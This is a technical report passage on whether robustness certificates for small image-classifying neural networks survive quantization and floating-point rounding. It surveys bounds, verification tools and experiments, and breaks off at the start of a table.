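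These figures need some care because the solver didn't finish every task within its two-hour limit. It completed 59 of the 100 radius computations at 4 bits and 68 at 6 bits, so the averages of 5 and 9 don't cover the same images. For the layout with two hidden layers, at a radius of 6, it decided every task at 8 and 10 bits, 26% at 4 bits, and 4% (two images) at 6 bits, so the shares of robust samples there are not comparable across bit widths. The 64-neuron layout gives the firmest evidence, since the solver decided at least 87% of tasks at every bit width and radius.

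The solver has the most difficulty near the radius where samples stop being robust, so the radius with the most unfinished tasks roughly marks that point. For the 100-neuron layout, this radius was 10 grey levels at 4 and 6 bits and 30 at 8 and 10 bits, which agrees with the reported trend.

Each combination of layout and width was trained only once, so some of the difference between widths could be chance variation between runs. The 6-bit network in the comparison of radii comes from Henzinger and colleagues, whose training framework the team used for the others. Networks trained for more bits were more robust, but none of the networks has a real-arithmetic original, so the results do not measure how many certificates survive rounding.

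*QEBVerif*, by an overlapping group of researchers, avoids the problem of separate training runs by quantizing one full-precision network, with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, to 4 and 8 bits after training. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.92% to 96.77% at 8 bits and 96.38% at 4 bits. The researchers checked 30 test images at radii of 3, 5 and 7 grey levels. The 8-bit version was robust on more of these 90 input regions than the 4-bit version. As the radius grew, the number of robust samples hardly changed at 8 bits but fell with each increase at 4 bits.

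They also bounded the deviation of the predicted class's score on each region. It was generally much smaller at 8 bits than at 4, and it grew clearly with the radius at 4 bits but barely at 8. They base their conjecture that fewer bits mean less robustness on this result, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one network, two bit-widths, and 30 images used three times each.

A larger set of measurements in *QEBVerif* supports the part of the conjecture that concerns deviation. For the same network at radius 3, the average width of the interval that contains the deviation fell from 3.14 at 4 bits to 1.46 at 6 bits and 1.02 at 8 bits. For a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, it fell from 50.3 to 12.7 to 6.2 at the same bit widths. These intervals are proven bounds and can be much wider than the true range of deviations, especially in deep networks, so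 the larger figures for the deeper network are partly due to looser analysis.

### Why single samples can move against the trend

In the post-training experiment, the share of robust samples rose with the number of bits, from 69.7% at 6 bits to 91.4% at 9. Zhang and colleagues also report that this share rises under quantization-aware training. They conclude that more bits improve robustness under quantization-aware training but not under post-training quantization, where Giacobbe's team had shown that robustness is not monotone. This contrast is misleading because the result from Giacobbe's team concerns single samples rather than shares.

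Adding bits did make some robust MNIST samples attackable. Giacobbe and colleagues report samples that were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, and their table gives a minimum number of such reversals. Eight samples that were attackable in real arithmetic were robust at 6 bits, but only four such samples were robust at 7. So at least four samples were robust at 6 bits and attackable at 7, even though the total number of robust samples rose from 170 to 211. Likewise, at least three samples were robust at 7 bits and attackable at 9, while the total rose from 211 to 223.

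A simplified model shows how both can happen. Each sample has a smallest margin within its radius, computed in real arithmetic. Rounding adds an error to this margin, and the sample becomes attackable if the error is negative and larger in magnitude than the margin. As in the one-input network, an extra bit roughly halves the size of the error but can also change its sign.

Suppose there are 300 robust samples, 100 each with smallest margins of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose also that the size of the quantization error is 0.8 at 6 bits, 0.4 at 7, 0.2 at 8 and 0.1 at 9. At each bit width, the error is positive for a new random half of the samples and negative for the rest.

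| Bits | Size of the error | Margins at risk | Attackable samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 | 150 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.15, 0.3 | 100 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 50 |
| 9 | 0.1 | none | 0 |

The number of attackable samples falls at each step, but some samples go from robust to attackable when the network gets an extra bit. At both 6 and 7 bits, the error is large enough to flip the 200 samples with margins of 0.15 and 0.3, so only its sign decides whether they are attackable. About 50 of them have a positive error at 6 bits and a negative one at 7, so they become attackable. Another 50 or so change from attackable to robust, which leaves the total for these 200 samples about the same. The whole improvement comes from the 100 samples with a margin of 0.6, because the error at 7 bits is too small to flip them.

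In real networks, the error varies between inputs within the ball, and the errors at different widths may not be independent. If the model is roughly right and margins are spread evenly around zero, the number of changed verdicts should about halve with each added bit. In the MNIST experiment it fell somewhat faster, from 69 to 20 to 8 to 2, and then stayed at 2. With so few images, that last step could be due to chance.

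The share of samples whose verdict changes can help a developer choose a bit-width, but it cannot be used to identify which samples have margins small enough to be at risk. For a particular certificate, the relevant quantities are that sample's margin and a bound on the deviation caused by quantization.

### The same number of bits can mean different rounding

The studies differ widely on how much a low bit-width reduces accuracy. Giacobbe and colleagues quantized a network to 6 bits after training, and it kept 73.4% accuracy on their 244 images. The network in *QEBVerif*, also quantized after training, kept 96.4% accuracy on the test set at 4 bits.

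Part of the explanation is how each team divides the bits. Giacobbe's team stores every number in the same format, which needs three bits for the whole part because activations can reach 7. At 6 bits, that leaves two fractional bits after the sign bit, so weights and activations are both multiples of 1/4. In the other experiment, the weights have no whole bits. A 4-bit weight has one sign bit and three fractional bits, so it is a multiple of 1/8 between −1 and 7/8, and the format clips any weight outside that range. The activations are unsigned and have two fractional bits, so they are multiples of 1/4 up to 3.75.

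The "4-bit" network thus has finer weights than the "6-bit" one, and equally fine activations. It also rounds to the nearest value, whereas Giacobbe's team truncates, and it doesn't round the output scores. At 8 bits, its format represents activations in multiples of 1/64, which the other format reaches only at 10 bits. The two networks also differ in their layers and training, so the number format doesn't explain all of the difference in accuracy. But a rule such as "verdicts are stable from 9 bits upward" applies only to the format in which it was measured. The number of fractional bits, the clipping range and the rounding rule carry over better from one network to another than the total bit-width does.

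Zhang and colleagues divide the bits nearly as the second experiment does, with one more fractional bit for weights than for activations. Their 4-bit networks therefore also had weights in steps of 1/8, and the weights could adapt to those steps during training. This probably helps explain why accuracy was flat from 4 to 10 bits, and why differences in robustness were the only visible drawback of using fewer bits.

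### A worst case over all inputs

Besides testing small perturbations, Giacobbe and colleagues tested how much a change of gender alone could alter a network's prediction. They trained a network to predict a student's maths score, from 0 to 100, from personal details such as gender, parents' level of education, lunch plans, and whether the student had taken a preparation course. The training data covered 1,000 students, among whom boys averaged 68.73 and girls 63.63. They then encoded two copies of the network in one formula, gave each copy a student who differed from the other only in gender, and raised the permitted difference between the predicted scores until the solver proved that no pair exceeded it.

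| Bits | Mean test error | Largest difference due to gender (proven limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.46 | 22 |
| 7 | 4.14 | 17 |
| 8 | 4.37 | 16 |
| 9 | 4.38 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 15 |

The limit grows from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits, but the test error does not. The 10-bit network has the highest average error, even though it shares the lowest limit with the 9-bit network. The test error is an average over typical students, while the limit comes from the worst pair of students that the features allow, so coarse rounding can raise the limit a lot without visibly changing the average.

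Most of the gap does not come from quantization. Even at 10 bits, predictions for two otherwise identical students can differ by 15 points, about three times the difference between the group averages in the data. The team used quantization-aware training at 7 bits, and the table has no row for real arithmetic, so there is no full-precision baseline for measuring the increase. The regular increase at lower bit widths is also a result for only one network, and the constructed one-input network shows that other networks need not follow the same pattern.

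### How small the networks are

All the exact robustness comparisons above use MNIST networks with 64 to 100 hidden neurons. The network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons has about 52,600 weights and biases, and one with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons has about 79,500. Networks that recognize objects in photographs have millions of weights.

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested a larger convolutional network, a type that applies the same small set of weights across the whole image. It had 2,238 neurons and a test accuracy of 98.56%. At 6 bits, they proved 99% of the tested samples robust, compared with 69.7% for the smaller network. They could not compare verdicts across precisions because every attempt at 7 bits and above ran out of time, and Reluplex failed on the real-arithmetic version because of numerical problems. Still, the 6-bit results show that a format that makes one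 network much less robust can leave another almost entirely robust, so the failure rates in the table at the start apply only to that classifier and number format.

Alsmann and colleagues found that quantization does not make formal verification easier, so exact methods remain impractical for larger networks. The available comparisons across bit-widths for these networks use weaker certificates. *ARQ* (2024) describes a way to choose a separate bit-width for each layer and reports results for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, on the photo collection ImageNet. Its certificates come from randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy, and takes the most common answer. A larger majority gives a larger Euclidean radius within which the answer cannot change, and this guarantee holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

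With the same number of bits in every layer, the average certified radius was 0.757 at 4 bits and 0.776 at 5 bits, an increase of about 2.5%. The fifth bit increased the number of single-bit operations by more than half, from 4.62 to 7.21 billion. How the bits were distributed among the layers had a greater effect on the radius. With the same number of operations as the 4-bit network, the method in *ARQ* reached 0.774, while HAQ, an older method that also mixes bit-widths, reached 0.683.

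The small gain from the fifth bit is consistent with robustness increasing with bit width, but this evidence differs from the MNIST counts. Here the certificate applies to the quantized network's vote over noisy copies of the input. No proof is carried over from a full-precision network, so these figures cannot show how many such proofs would fail after quantization. A good result on one measure of robustness also doesn't imply a good result on the other. In the same work, an 8-bit network trained to resist attacks did about as well under random noise as a network with random weights.

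## When does a certificate provably survive quantization?

A certificate carries over to the quantized network if rounding changes the outputs by less than the margin everywhere in the ball. To make this precise, write f for the real-arithmetic network, g for the quantized one, and a for the class that f assigns to the sample. Suppose that on every input x′ in the ball, the two networks' scores for a class i differ by at most Dᵢ. Then for every competing class j,

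gₐ(x′) − gⱼ(x′) ≥ fₐ(x′) − fⱼ(x′) − (Dₐ + Dⱼ).

In the worst case, rounding lowers the winning score by Dₐ and raises the competing score by Dⱼ, so the margin shrinks by Dₐ + Dⱼ. If the real margin exceeds this sum for every competing class and every input in the ball, the quantized margin stays positive, and the quantized network puts the whole ball in class a, as the original does.

An ordinary certificate isn't enough to check this condition, because it establishes only that the margin is above zero, not how far above. Many incomplete verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin to reach their verdict. A complete verifier can directly check whether the margin exceeds a required constant, since subtracting a constant from one output leaves the network piecewise linear.

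The upper bound on the deviation must also be proved for the whole ball. Running both networks on the sample, or on a thousand test images, shows only that the deviation is at least the largest difference observed.

The sum Dₐ + Dⱼ can overestimate the change in the margin, because errors with the same sign partly cancel. A direct bound on that change is never looser than the sum and can be much tighter.

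The argument works for any two networks with similar outputs, and a certificate can transfer from either one to the other. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) applies it to pruning, which deletes weights. The method verifies the pruned network, because it needs fewer solver variables, and then transfers the result to the original. If each output differs by at most τ between the two networks throughout the ball, each margin differs by at most 2τ.

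### Bounding the deviation layer by layer

The simplest way to bound the deviation follows it through the network. Let eₖ be the rounding error that layer k adds by itself, meaning the largest difference between the quantized layer and the real one when both receive the same numbers. Let Lₖ be the Lipschitz constant of the real layer, the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference between two inputs. The gap dₖ between the two networks after layer k then has two parts, the new error and the stretched old gap:

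dₖ ≤ eₖ + Lₖ · dₖ₋₁.

For three layers, this unrolls to d₃ ≤ e₃ + L₃e₂ + L₃L₂e₁. In general, the deviation is at most the sum of each layer's rounding error times the Lipschitz constants of all later layers. If the device also rounds the input, the bound gains one more term, the input's rounding error times the Lipschitz constants of all layers.

Only the real-valued layers need Lipschitz constants. The quantized layers have no useful ones, because a staircase function can jump by a full step between two inputs that are arbitrarily close. Murray separates the two effects in the same way for floating-point rounding.

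If the gap is measured as the largest difference in any single neuron, a layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest sum of absolute weights entering one neuron, and ReLU never increases it. Under the fixed-point rule of Giacobbe and colleagues, each weight and bias is off by up to half a step of 2^−F, and the final shift loses up to a full step. A neuron's rounding error is therefore at most (S/2 + 3/2) steps, where S is the sum of the absolute values of its inputs.

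For the first layer of an MNIST classifier and an image whose pixel values add up to 100, the bound is 51.5 steps, or about 3.2 in Q4. Nearly all of it comes from the weights. The bound assumes that every weight was rounded in the most harmful direction, but real rounding errors have mixed signs and mostly cancel. If 100 pixels had the value 1, the rest were 0, and the weight errors were independent and evenly spread, the weights would typically contribute about 3 steps instead of 50. Better tools therefore use the actual rounded weights, which are known once the developer has quantized the network.

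As long as the format clips no weights, the whole bound has the form C · 2^−F, where F is the number of fractional bits and C depends on the network and the ball. A certificate with smallest margin m therefore survives whenever F > log₂(C/m), and each doubling of C requires one more bit. Deeper networks can need more bits because errors can grow as they pass through the layers. If each of ten layers can double a difference, the first layer's error can grow by a factor of 2^9 before it reaches the output, and compensating for that takes nine extra bits.

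### The bound on the one-input network

The one-input network from the earlier section, with sample 3/2 and radius 1, shows how loose the bound can be. Its smallest real margin is 1/2, and only its top output can deviate.

Precision can be lost only at the two multiplications by 3/2, and each truncation loses less than 2^−F. The first error passes through the subtraction, the second multiplication by 3/2 and the multiplication by 8, so it grows by a factor of 12. The second error passes only through the multiplication by 8. The deviation is therefore below (12 + 8) × 2^−F = 20 × 2^−F. This bound first drops below 1/2 at F = 6, where it is about 0.31.

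Only the second truncation error can lower the top output, because the subtraction reverses the effect of the first. The calculation counts both errors as lowering the output, but the second lowers it by less than 8 × 2^−F. With F = 4 this is less than 8/16 = 1/2, so four fractional bits suffice.

| F | Bound on the deviation (20 × 2^−F) | Bound on the drop (8 × 2^−F) | True error of the top output | Network at this sample |
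|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 too high | robust |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 too low | attackable |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | robust |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 | robust |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0 | robust |
| 6 | 0.3125 | 0.125 | 0 | robust |

In fact, F = 3 is enough, because Q3 happens to store every value in the chain exactly. The bound doesn't account for this because it depends only on the step size and the weights. It halves with each added bit, while the true deviation stays at 1 and then drops to 0.

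The condition is sufficient but not necessary, even when the deviation is known exactly. Q1's true deviation is 1, twice the smallest margin, so it fails the condition. It is still robust at this sample because its error favors the correct class. A failed check should therefore be reported as "unknown", never as "not robust".

### Tracking the difference between two networks

Subtracting one network's output range from the other's gives a loose bound on the deviation, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. The bound is loose even for one multiplication. If f(x) = 2.1x and g(x) = 2x for x between −1 and 1, the outputs lie in [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting the ranges gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The true difference is 0.1x, which stays within [−0.1, 0.1].

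Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, avoided this by pairing each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and computing the range of their difference directly. They call this differential verification. For a weight w that rounding changes to w′, and an input x that has already drifted to x′,

w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x.

The first term carries the old difference forward and the second adds the error from rounding this weight. This is the layer-wise bound with the actual weights and their signs instead of Lipschitz constants.

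The main difficulty is ReLU. In the example above, applying ReLU to both functions gives ranges of [0, 2.1] and [0, 2], and subtracting these ranges gives [−2, 2.1]. But ReLU never enlarges the difference between two numbers, so a difference within [−0.1, 0.1] stays in that range after ReLU. The tool checks whether each neuron in a pair is always active, always inactive or possibly either, and uses the rule that gives the tightest safe bound for each case.

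Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the gain with a network that has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons, whose weights they round to whole numbers. One input ranges from 4 to 6 and the other from 1 to 5. Subtracting the two networks' output ranges bounds the difference between their outputs from −25.76 to 22.93. Joining the networks into one that outputs the difference and running an existing verifier on it gives bounds of −21.36 to 19.13. One pass of ReluDiff gives −0.53 to 6.81.

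If the range is still too wide to prove the desired bound, ReluDiff tests some concrete inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it splits the input region and analyses each part separately. It chooses the input to split by comparing the two networks' gradients, which indicate where a split will narrow the difference most. Smaller regions help because more neurons stay on one side of zero, where ReLU is linear.

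The older verifiers couldn't prove even that a network and an identical copy of it always give the same output. DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, failed however long it ran, and ReluVal, which also splits regions, timed out after several hours. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second. On 842 properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and human activity recognition, ReluDiff proved 745, while no other tool proved more than 413. Later work by the same group tightened the ranges further, and another extension covers recurrent networks, which process sequences.

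These tools compare two networks with different weights and unrounded activations. They therefore suit a model with rounded weights and floating-point activations, but their bounds can be wrong for integer hardware. *QEBVerif* gives a small example with 4-bit weights and activations. Over one input region, the largest deviation is 0.044 if only the weights are rounded and 0.067 if the activations are rounded as well. A proven bound of 0.05 for the first version would therefore not hold for the second.

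### Deviation bounds for integer networks

*QEBVerif* extends differential verification to networks with rounded activations. It first computes a range for every neuron in both the original and the quantized network. It then passes ranges for the difference between the two networks' neurons through the layers, widening the range at every hidden neuron by half a quantization step in both directions, the most that rounding to the nearest value can add. The quantized network clips its activations at a maximum while the original doesn't, so the number of cases at each pair of neurons grows from 9 to 18.

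The comparison has to start at the input, because the two networks can represent the same pixel differently. An 8-bit pixel with the value 255 enters the original network as 255/255 = 1 but represents 255/256 in the quantized network's format. The inputs can therefore differ by up to 1/256 before the first layer.

Widening every neuron's range separately loses accuracy because it ignores how the neurons depend on the same input. A second version bounds both networks above and below by linear functions of the input and subtracts those functions, so the common part cancels before the method computes any numbers. The table compares this version with the naive approach of analysing the networks separately, using 8-bit MNIST networks and 30 images with a radius of 3 grey levels. Each width in the table is the width of the range containing the predicted class's deviation. Each image has five tasks,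 which are to prove that the deviation is below 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, for a total of 150 tasks per network.

| Hidden layers | Weights and biases | Width, separate analysis | Tasks proved | Width, differences tracked | Tasks proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 79,500 | 7.95 | 64 | 1.02 | 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 89,600 | 24.58 | 0 | 2.14 | 108 |
| 3 × 100 | 99,700 | 55.42 | 0 | 3.48 | 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 669,700 | 32.43 | 1 | 2.39 | 128 |
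| 4 × 1,024 | 3,963,000 | 226.1 | 0 | 6.20 | 27 |

Tracking differences made the ranges 8 to 36 times narrower. Depth widened the ranges more than size did. The network with three layers of 100 neurons had a wider range than the one with two layers of 512, although it had less than a sixth as many weights. The analysis took about 1.4 seconds per image for the smallest network and more than four and a half minutes for the largest.

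Where the ranges don't settle a task, the tool turns both networks, the input region and the claimed bound into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver searches for an input that violates the bound, which makes the method complete if the solver has enough time. With an hour per task, the ranges alone proved 60% of the tasks on the collision-avoidance and MNIST networks, and adding the solver raised the share to 86%. Giving the solver the difference ranges of the hidden neurons as extra constraints raised it to 89%. The researchers left the largest network out of this experiment to save time.

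Tracking differences sometimes does worse than separate analysis. On a collision-avoidance network quantized to 4 bits, the linear version gave an average width of 145.7, against 0.70 for separate analysis. Rounding errors at 4 bits are large and grow from layer to layer, while separate analysis benefits from clipping, which keeps 4-bit activations in this format from exceeding 3.75. At 8 bits the linear version did better, with a width of 0.01 against 3.57, and the tool proved 24 of 25 tasks. But when the radius was 26 instead of 3, the width at 8 bits was 209.6 and the tool proved only 5 tasks.

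None of these results alone transfers a robustness certificate, because the tool bounds only the predicted class's score. The margin condition also requires bounds on the competing scores' deviations, or bounds on the margins' deviations instead. Adding a final layer that subtracts the scores from one another would let the same propagation bound the margins directly. Based on the published widths, if the competing scores of the largest network deviated as much as the predicted one and the ranges were centred on zero, a certificate would need a margin of about 6.2 throughout the ball to carry over at 8 bits.

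Another approach bounds the worst-case error using semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization more general than linear programming. According to *QEBVerif*, this approach had scaled only to networks with one input, one output and up to four hidden layers of ten neurons.

### Certificates against changed weights

Another way to reason about quantization is to ask how much the weights can change, in any direction, without changing the network's answer. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao et al., 2020) computes such a tolerance for a given image. The method fixes the image, treats the weights of one layer as the unknowns, and bounds each later ReLU with a straight line above it and one below it, which gives linear bounds on the scores. A binary search then finds the largest weight change at which the lower bound on the winning score still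 exceeds the upper bound on every other score.

The tolerance determines how many fractional bits are enough. Rounding to F fractional bits moves a weight by at most 2^−(F+1), so the image keeps its class if 2^−(F+1) is below the tolerance. The table applies this to a ten-layer MNIST network, using the tolerances that Weng and colleagues report for each of the last four layers. The bit counts are this report's own calculations.

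| Layer | Certified tolerance per weight | Fractional bits needed | Change made by a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 6 | 0.073 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 11 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 15 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 18 | 0.042 |

The required precision rises by three to five bits with each layer back from the output, and by the seventh layer the requirement is useless for a low-bit network. Most of this increase probably comes from looseness in the proof. The last column shows how far an attacker had to move that layer's weights to make the network misclassify chosen images. This distance falls by less than half between the last layer and the seventh, while the certified tolerance falls by a factor of about 4,000. The tolerance and the attack may involve different images, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Weng and colleagues attribute the fall in certified tolerance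 to linear bounds that loosen with every layer they cross.

These certificates also cover less than a robustness certificate because each concerns a single unperturbed image. They can show that quantization preserves clean accuracy, but not that every input in a ball around the image keeps the same class. They also assume that activations are not rounded. Rounding several layers at once requires a joint bound, which Weng and colleagues derive by combining the single-layer result with interval arithmetic.

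They use the tolerance to improve quantization by keeping each weight within a set distance of its original value while the training program chooses low-bit weights. They normally set this distance to the median certified tolerance of 100 training images. On an eight-layer network for house-number photographs, this improved test accuracy by around 10%. In another test, a six-layer network with 6-bit weights had 83% accuracy when the distance was the largest certified tolerance and 76.1% when it was ten times that.

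The gain is empirical. Half of the images have a tolerance below the median, so the constraint doesn't certify them. A 6-bit layer in this scheme also has only 33 different weight values, too few for each of its thousands of different original weights to have one within a few millionths. In layers with tolerances that small, the constraint probably pulls the weights towards their original values without guaranteeing robustness. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), Tsai, Hsu and colleagues apply a related idea during the original training. They add a term derived from the worst-case growth of weight errors to the training objective, then measure test accuracy after rounding the weights.

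### Reusing the proof instead of the verdict

If no deviation bound is tight enough, the developer can verify the quantized network itself, reusing part of the full-precision network's proof to save time. The FANC tool from *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) does this.

The baseline verifier encloses all possible values of each layer in a geometric shape, such as a box, and computes these shapes layer by layer up to the output. FANC first creates templates from the original network. A template is a large region of values at an intermediate layer from which the rest of the network provably gives the correct class. FANC expands each template from the values that the sample produces and stops before the proof fails.

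For each quantized version, the tool checks once that the layers after the template still map it to the correct class. It then passes each input region only as far as the template's layer. If the resulting shape fits inside the template, the proof is finished; otherwise, the verifier continues to the output as usual.

In FANC's small example, the template allows one neuron to range from 0.5 to 3.5 and the other from −2 to 1. In one approximate network, all three input regions land inside the template. In the other, one region extends beyond it along the second neuron, so FANC stretches the template slightly in that direction before checking it. FANC chooses the direction by running the sample through the original and approximate networks and comparing their values at that layer, which takes much less computation than a new proof.

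The speedup depends on how many input regions share a template. An attacker who can change any 2-by-2 patch of an MNIST image has 729 possible positions, and each position is a separate region to verify. If a template at layer 3 of a seven-layer network covers 80% of the regions, the average region passes through 3.8 layers instead of 7. Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on robustly trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with weights converted to 16-bit floating point, 16-bit integers and 8-bit integers. FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as the baseline verifier, DeepZ, with a median of 1.55.

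Despite its name, proof transfer proves the result again for the new network, using the original proof only to find a good template. This makes it safer in one respect than the margin condition, which relies on a deviation bound. Ugare and colleagues measure how far each layer's output moves after approximation, but only on sample inputs and only to describe the networks for which templates are likely to fit.

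The new proof covers only the arithmetic that the verifier models. Ugare and colleagues describe quantization mainly as reducing the precision of the weights, and their worked example changes only weights. If the verifier models the 8-bit network as rounded weights with real arithmetic, the certificate does not account for the rounding of activations.

Recent work suggests that templates have limited room for improvement. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) introduces FastCert, which chooses the layers and the number of templates automatically and uses none where they are unlikely to help. FastCert was 1.3 times as fast on average as an existing template method. In settings where templates worked well, it was only 1.13 times as fast, and in some cases it was slightly slower. This suggests that much of the overall gain came from avoiding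 templates where they waste time. The paper studies sharing proofs between input regions of the same network, the step that makes FANC worthwhile.

### Choosing the bit-width from an error bound

A developer can also use the margin condition to choose a format, by fixing the largest acceptable deviation and finding the lowest-precision format that provably stays within it. Precision can vary by layer. In the one-input network, the simple bound requires six fractional bits if every layer uses the same format. Six bits after the first multiplication and five after the second also work, because 12/64 + 8/32 is about 0.44, which is below the margin of 1/2. The first layer gets the extra bit because more layers amplify its error.

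Lohar and colleagues automated this choice in 2023 for fixed-point networks, mainly small controllers in embedded systems. Their method uses a mixed-integer linear program to choose the number of bits in each layer, minimizing a cost function subject to a proven bound on the output error. It also reserves enough bits for the integer part of each number to rule out overflow, which would invalidate the error bound.

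Szász and colleagues suggest this line of work as a way to get verification that holds on real devices. A floating-point sum can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so one bound may not cover every device. Integer addition without overflow gives the same result in any order, so a fixed-point bound applies to every device that follows the same rounding rule.

CEG4N, a 2022 tool by Matos and colleagues, searches for a bit-width without using an error bound. It first finds the format with the fewest bits in which the network classifies every input on a list correctly. A verifier then looks for an input that the original and quantized networks classify differently. If it finds one, the tool adds that input to the list and searches again.

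The one-input network illustrates such a loop. Suppose the developer wants robustness with radius 1 at the samples 3/2 and 9/2, where the network is robust in real arithmetic. Q1 classifies both samples correctly, but the verifier finds that it puts 7/2 in class top. With 7/2 added to the list, the smallest format that classifies every listed input correctly is Q2, but the verifier finds that Q2 puts 9/4 in class bottom. With 9/4 added too, the next candidate is Q3, which classifies all four inputs correctly and passes verification.

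The loop stops at three fractional bits, the true minimum, whereas the simple error bound led to six. Each round requires an exact proof about the quantized network, which is practical only for small networks.

### Certificates with small margins

No fixed bit-width guarantees that every certificate survives, because some certificates will have margins smaller than the deviation bound, however tight it is. Samples can lie at any distance from the decision boundary, so a large enough test set will usually contain certified samples whose margin is nearly zero at the edge of the ball.

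A loose bound on the rounding error causes more certificates to be lost. The simplified model from the previous section has 100 robust samples at each of three margins, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6. At 8 bits, a rounding error of 0.2 in the margin made 50 of these 300 samples attackable. If the proven bound is twice the true error, only the 100 samples with a margin of 0.6 pass the check, although 250 are still robust. At 9 bits, 200 pass and all 300 are robust, and at 10 bits all 300 pass. Each time the looseness of the bound doubles, keeping the same certificates takes one more bit.

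The lower bound on the margin is often loose too, since it usually comes from an incomplete verifier. The condition also compares the smallest margin with the largest deviation, even if they occur at different inputs. Splitting the ball into smaller regions and checking each separately reduces both problems, but the number of regions grows quickly with the number of pixels.

A developer can also keep the certificate and accept a smaller radius. Suppose the margin at the sample is 3 and can change by at most 5 per unit of distance. It then stays positive up to a distance of 3/5 = 0.6. If quantization can reduce the margin by at most 1 anywhere within that distance, the quantized network is still robust up to a distance of (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. The certificate disappears only if the possible reduction exceeds the margin at the sample.

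*SimCert* (2026) instead gives a probabilistic certificate that a compressed network behaves like the original. This is a weaker guarantee against an attacker. If the probability refers to inputs drawn at random, the compressed network can still fail on a tiny share of inputs, and an attacker searches for those inputs.

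## Does a certificate hold for the floating-point network before it is quantized?

A 32-bit network also rounds its results, so a certificate for the real-arithmetic network can be false even before quantization. In ordinarily trained 32-bit networks, the rounding error is so small that false certificates occur only in extreme cases. But most verifiers do not check how small the error is, and someone who supplies a network can make it large.

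### Rounding and the order of additions

A floating-point number is a fixed number of significant bits multiplied by a power of two. The 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats keep 11, 24 and 53 significant bits. Rounding to nearest changes a number by at most a fixed fraction of its size, about 5 × 10^−4 in 16 bits, 6 × 10^−8 in 32 bits and 10^−16 in 64 bits. In fixed point, rounding changes a number by at most a fixed amount, whatever the number's size.

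Rounding error scales with the size of the result, so a small number can vanish when a computer adds it to a large one. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 1/256 apart. Adding 0.001 to 4 gives 4 again, and a program that does this a thousand times still has 4. If it adds the thousand small numbers first and the 4 last, it gets close to the correct answer, 5.

The formula for a neuron doesn't specify the order in which to add its terms, so the software chooses one. According to Szász and colleagues, the choice can depend on the processor, the memory size, the software library and the number of images processed together, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run.

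Rounding can also break a mathematical property of a function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which in real arithmetic never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.0000029.

### False certificates from an exact verifier

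Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate certificates. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the robustness question into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to a 64-bit floating-point solver. They trained small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 to resist attacks and picked 32 certified test images from each dataset.

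They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, which left the smallest margin within the radius close to zero. Then they searched near the worst input within that radius for one that the network misclassified when run. They repeated this for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, and found a false certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest GPU method, which rearranges the calculation to save multiplications and loses more precision, accounted for 32 of the 82. The other four had between 8 and 18 each, so the attack could show a certificate to be false for one implementation and fail on another.

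The failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard moved every image to the edge of what the verifier would accept. But they also proved that such images exist for any continuous network that is robust at some sample of a class and doesn't put every input in that class. For any positive number, such a network has a sample whose smallest margin is positive but below that number, so extra precision makes false certificates rarer but never rules them out.

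An incomplete verifier has some protection against rounding error because its loose bounds mean it needs a larger true margin to certify an input. CROWN, which encloses each neuron's output between linear functions, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. The larger margin covered the rounding error here. When Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the input, however, CROWN also issued a false certificate, and they found inputs that refuted it on all five implementations.

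### How large the effect is in trained networks

Murray tested whether this looseness protects ordinary networks from rounding, using a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. The certifier accepts a sample if every margin exceeds L · ε, where L bounds how fast that margin can change with the input. L is a single number for the whole network and usually much too large, which makes the certifier very conservative. The certifier, which Tobler, Syeda and Murray had formally verified, computes in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own.

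It still issues false certificates. Murray started from test images and moved towards the decision boundary until a certified point and a misclassified point were almost identical. This search found 30 counterexamples for each of three networks, which classify MNIST digits, Fashion MNIST clothing pictures and CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Format | Largest relative rounding error | Radii at which false certificates turned up |
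|---|---|---|
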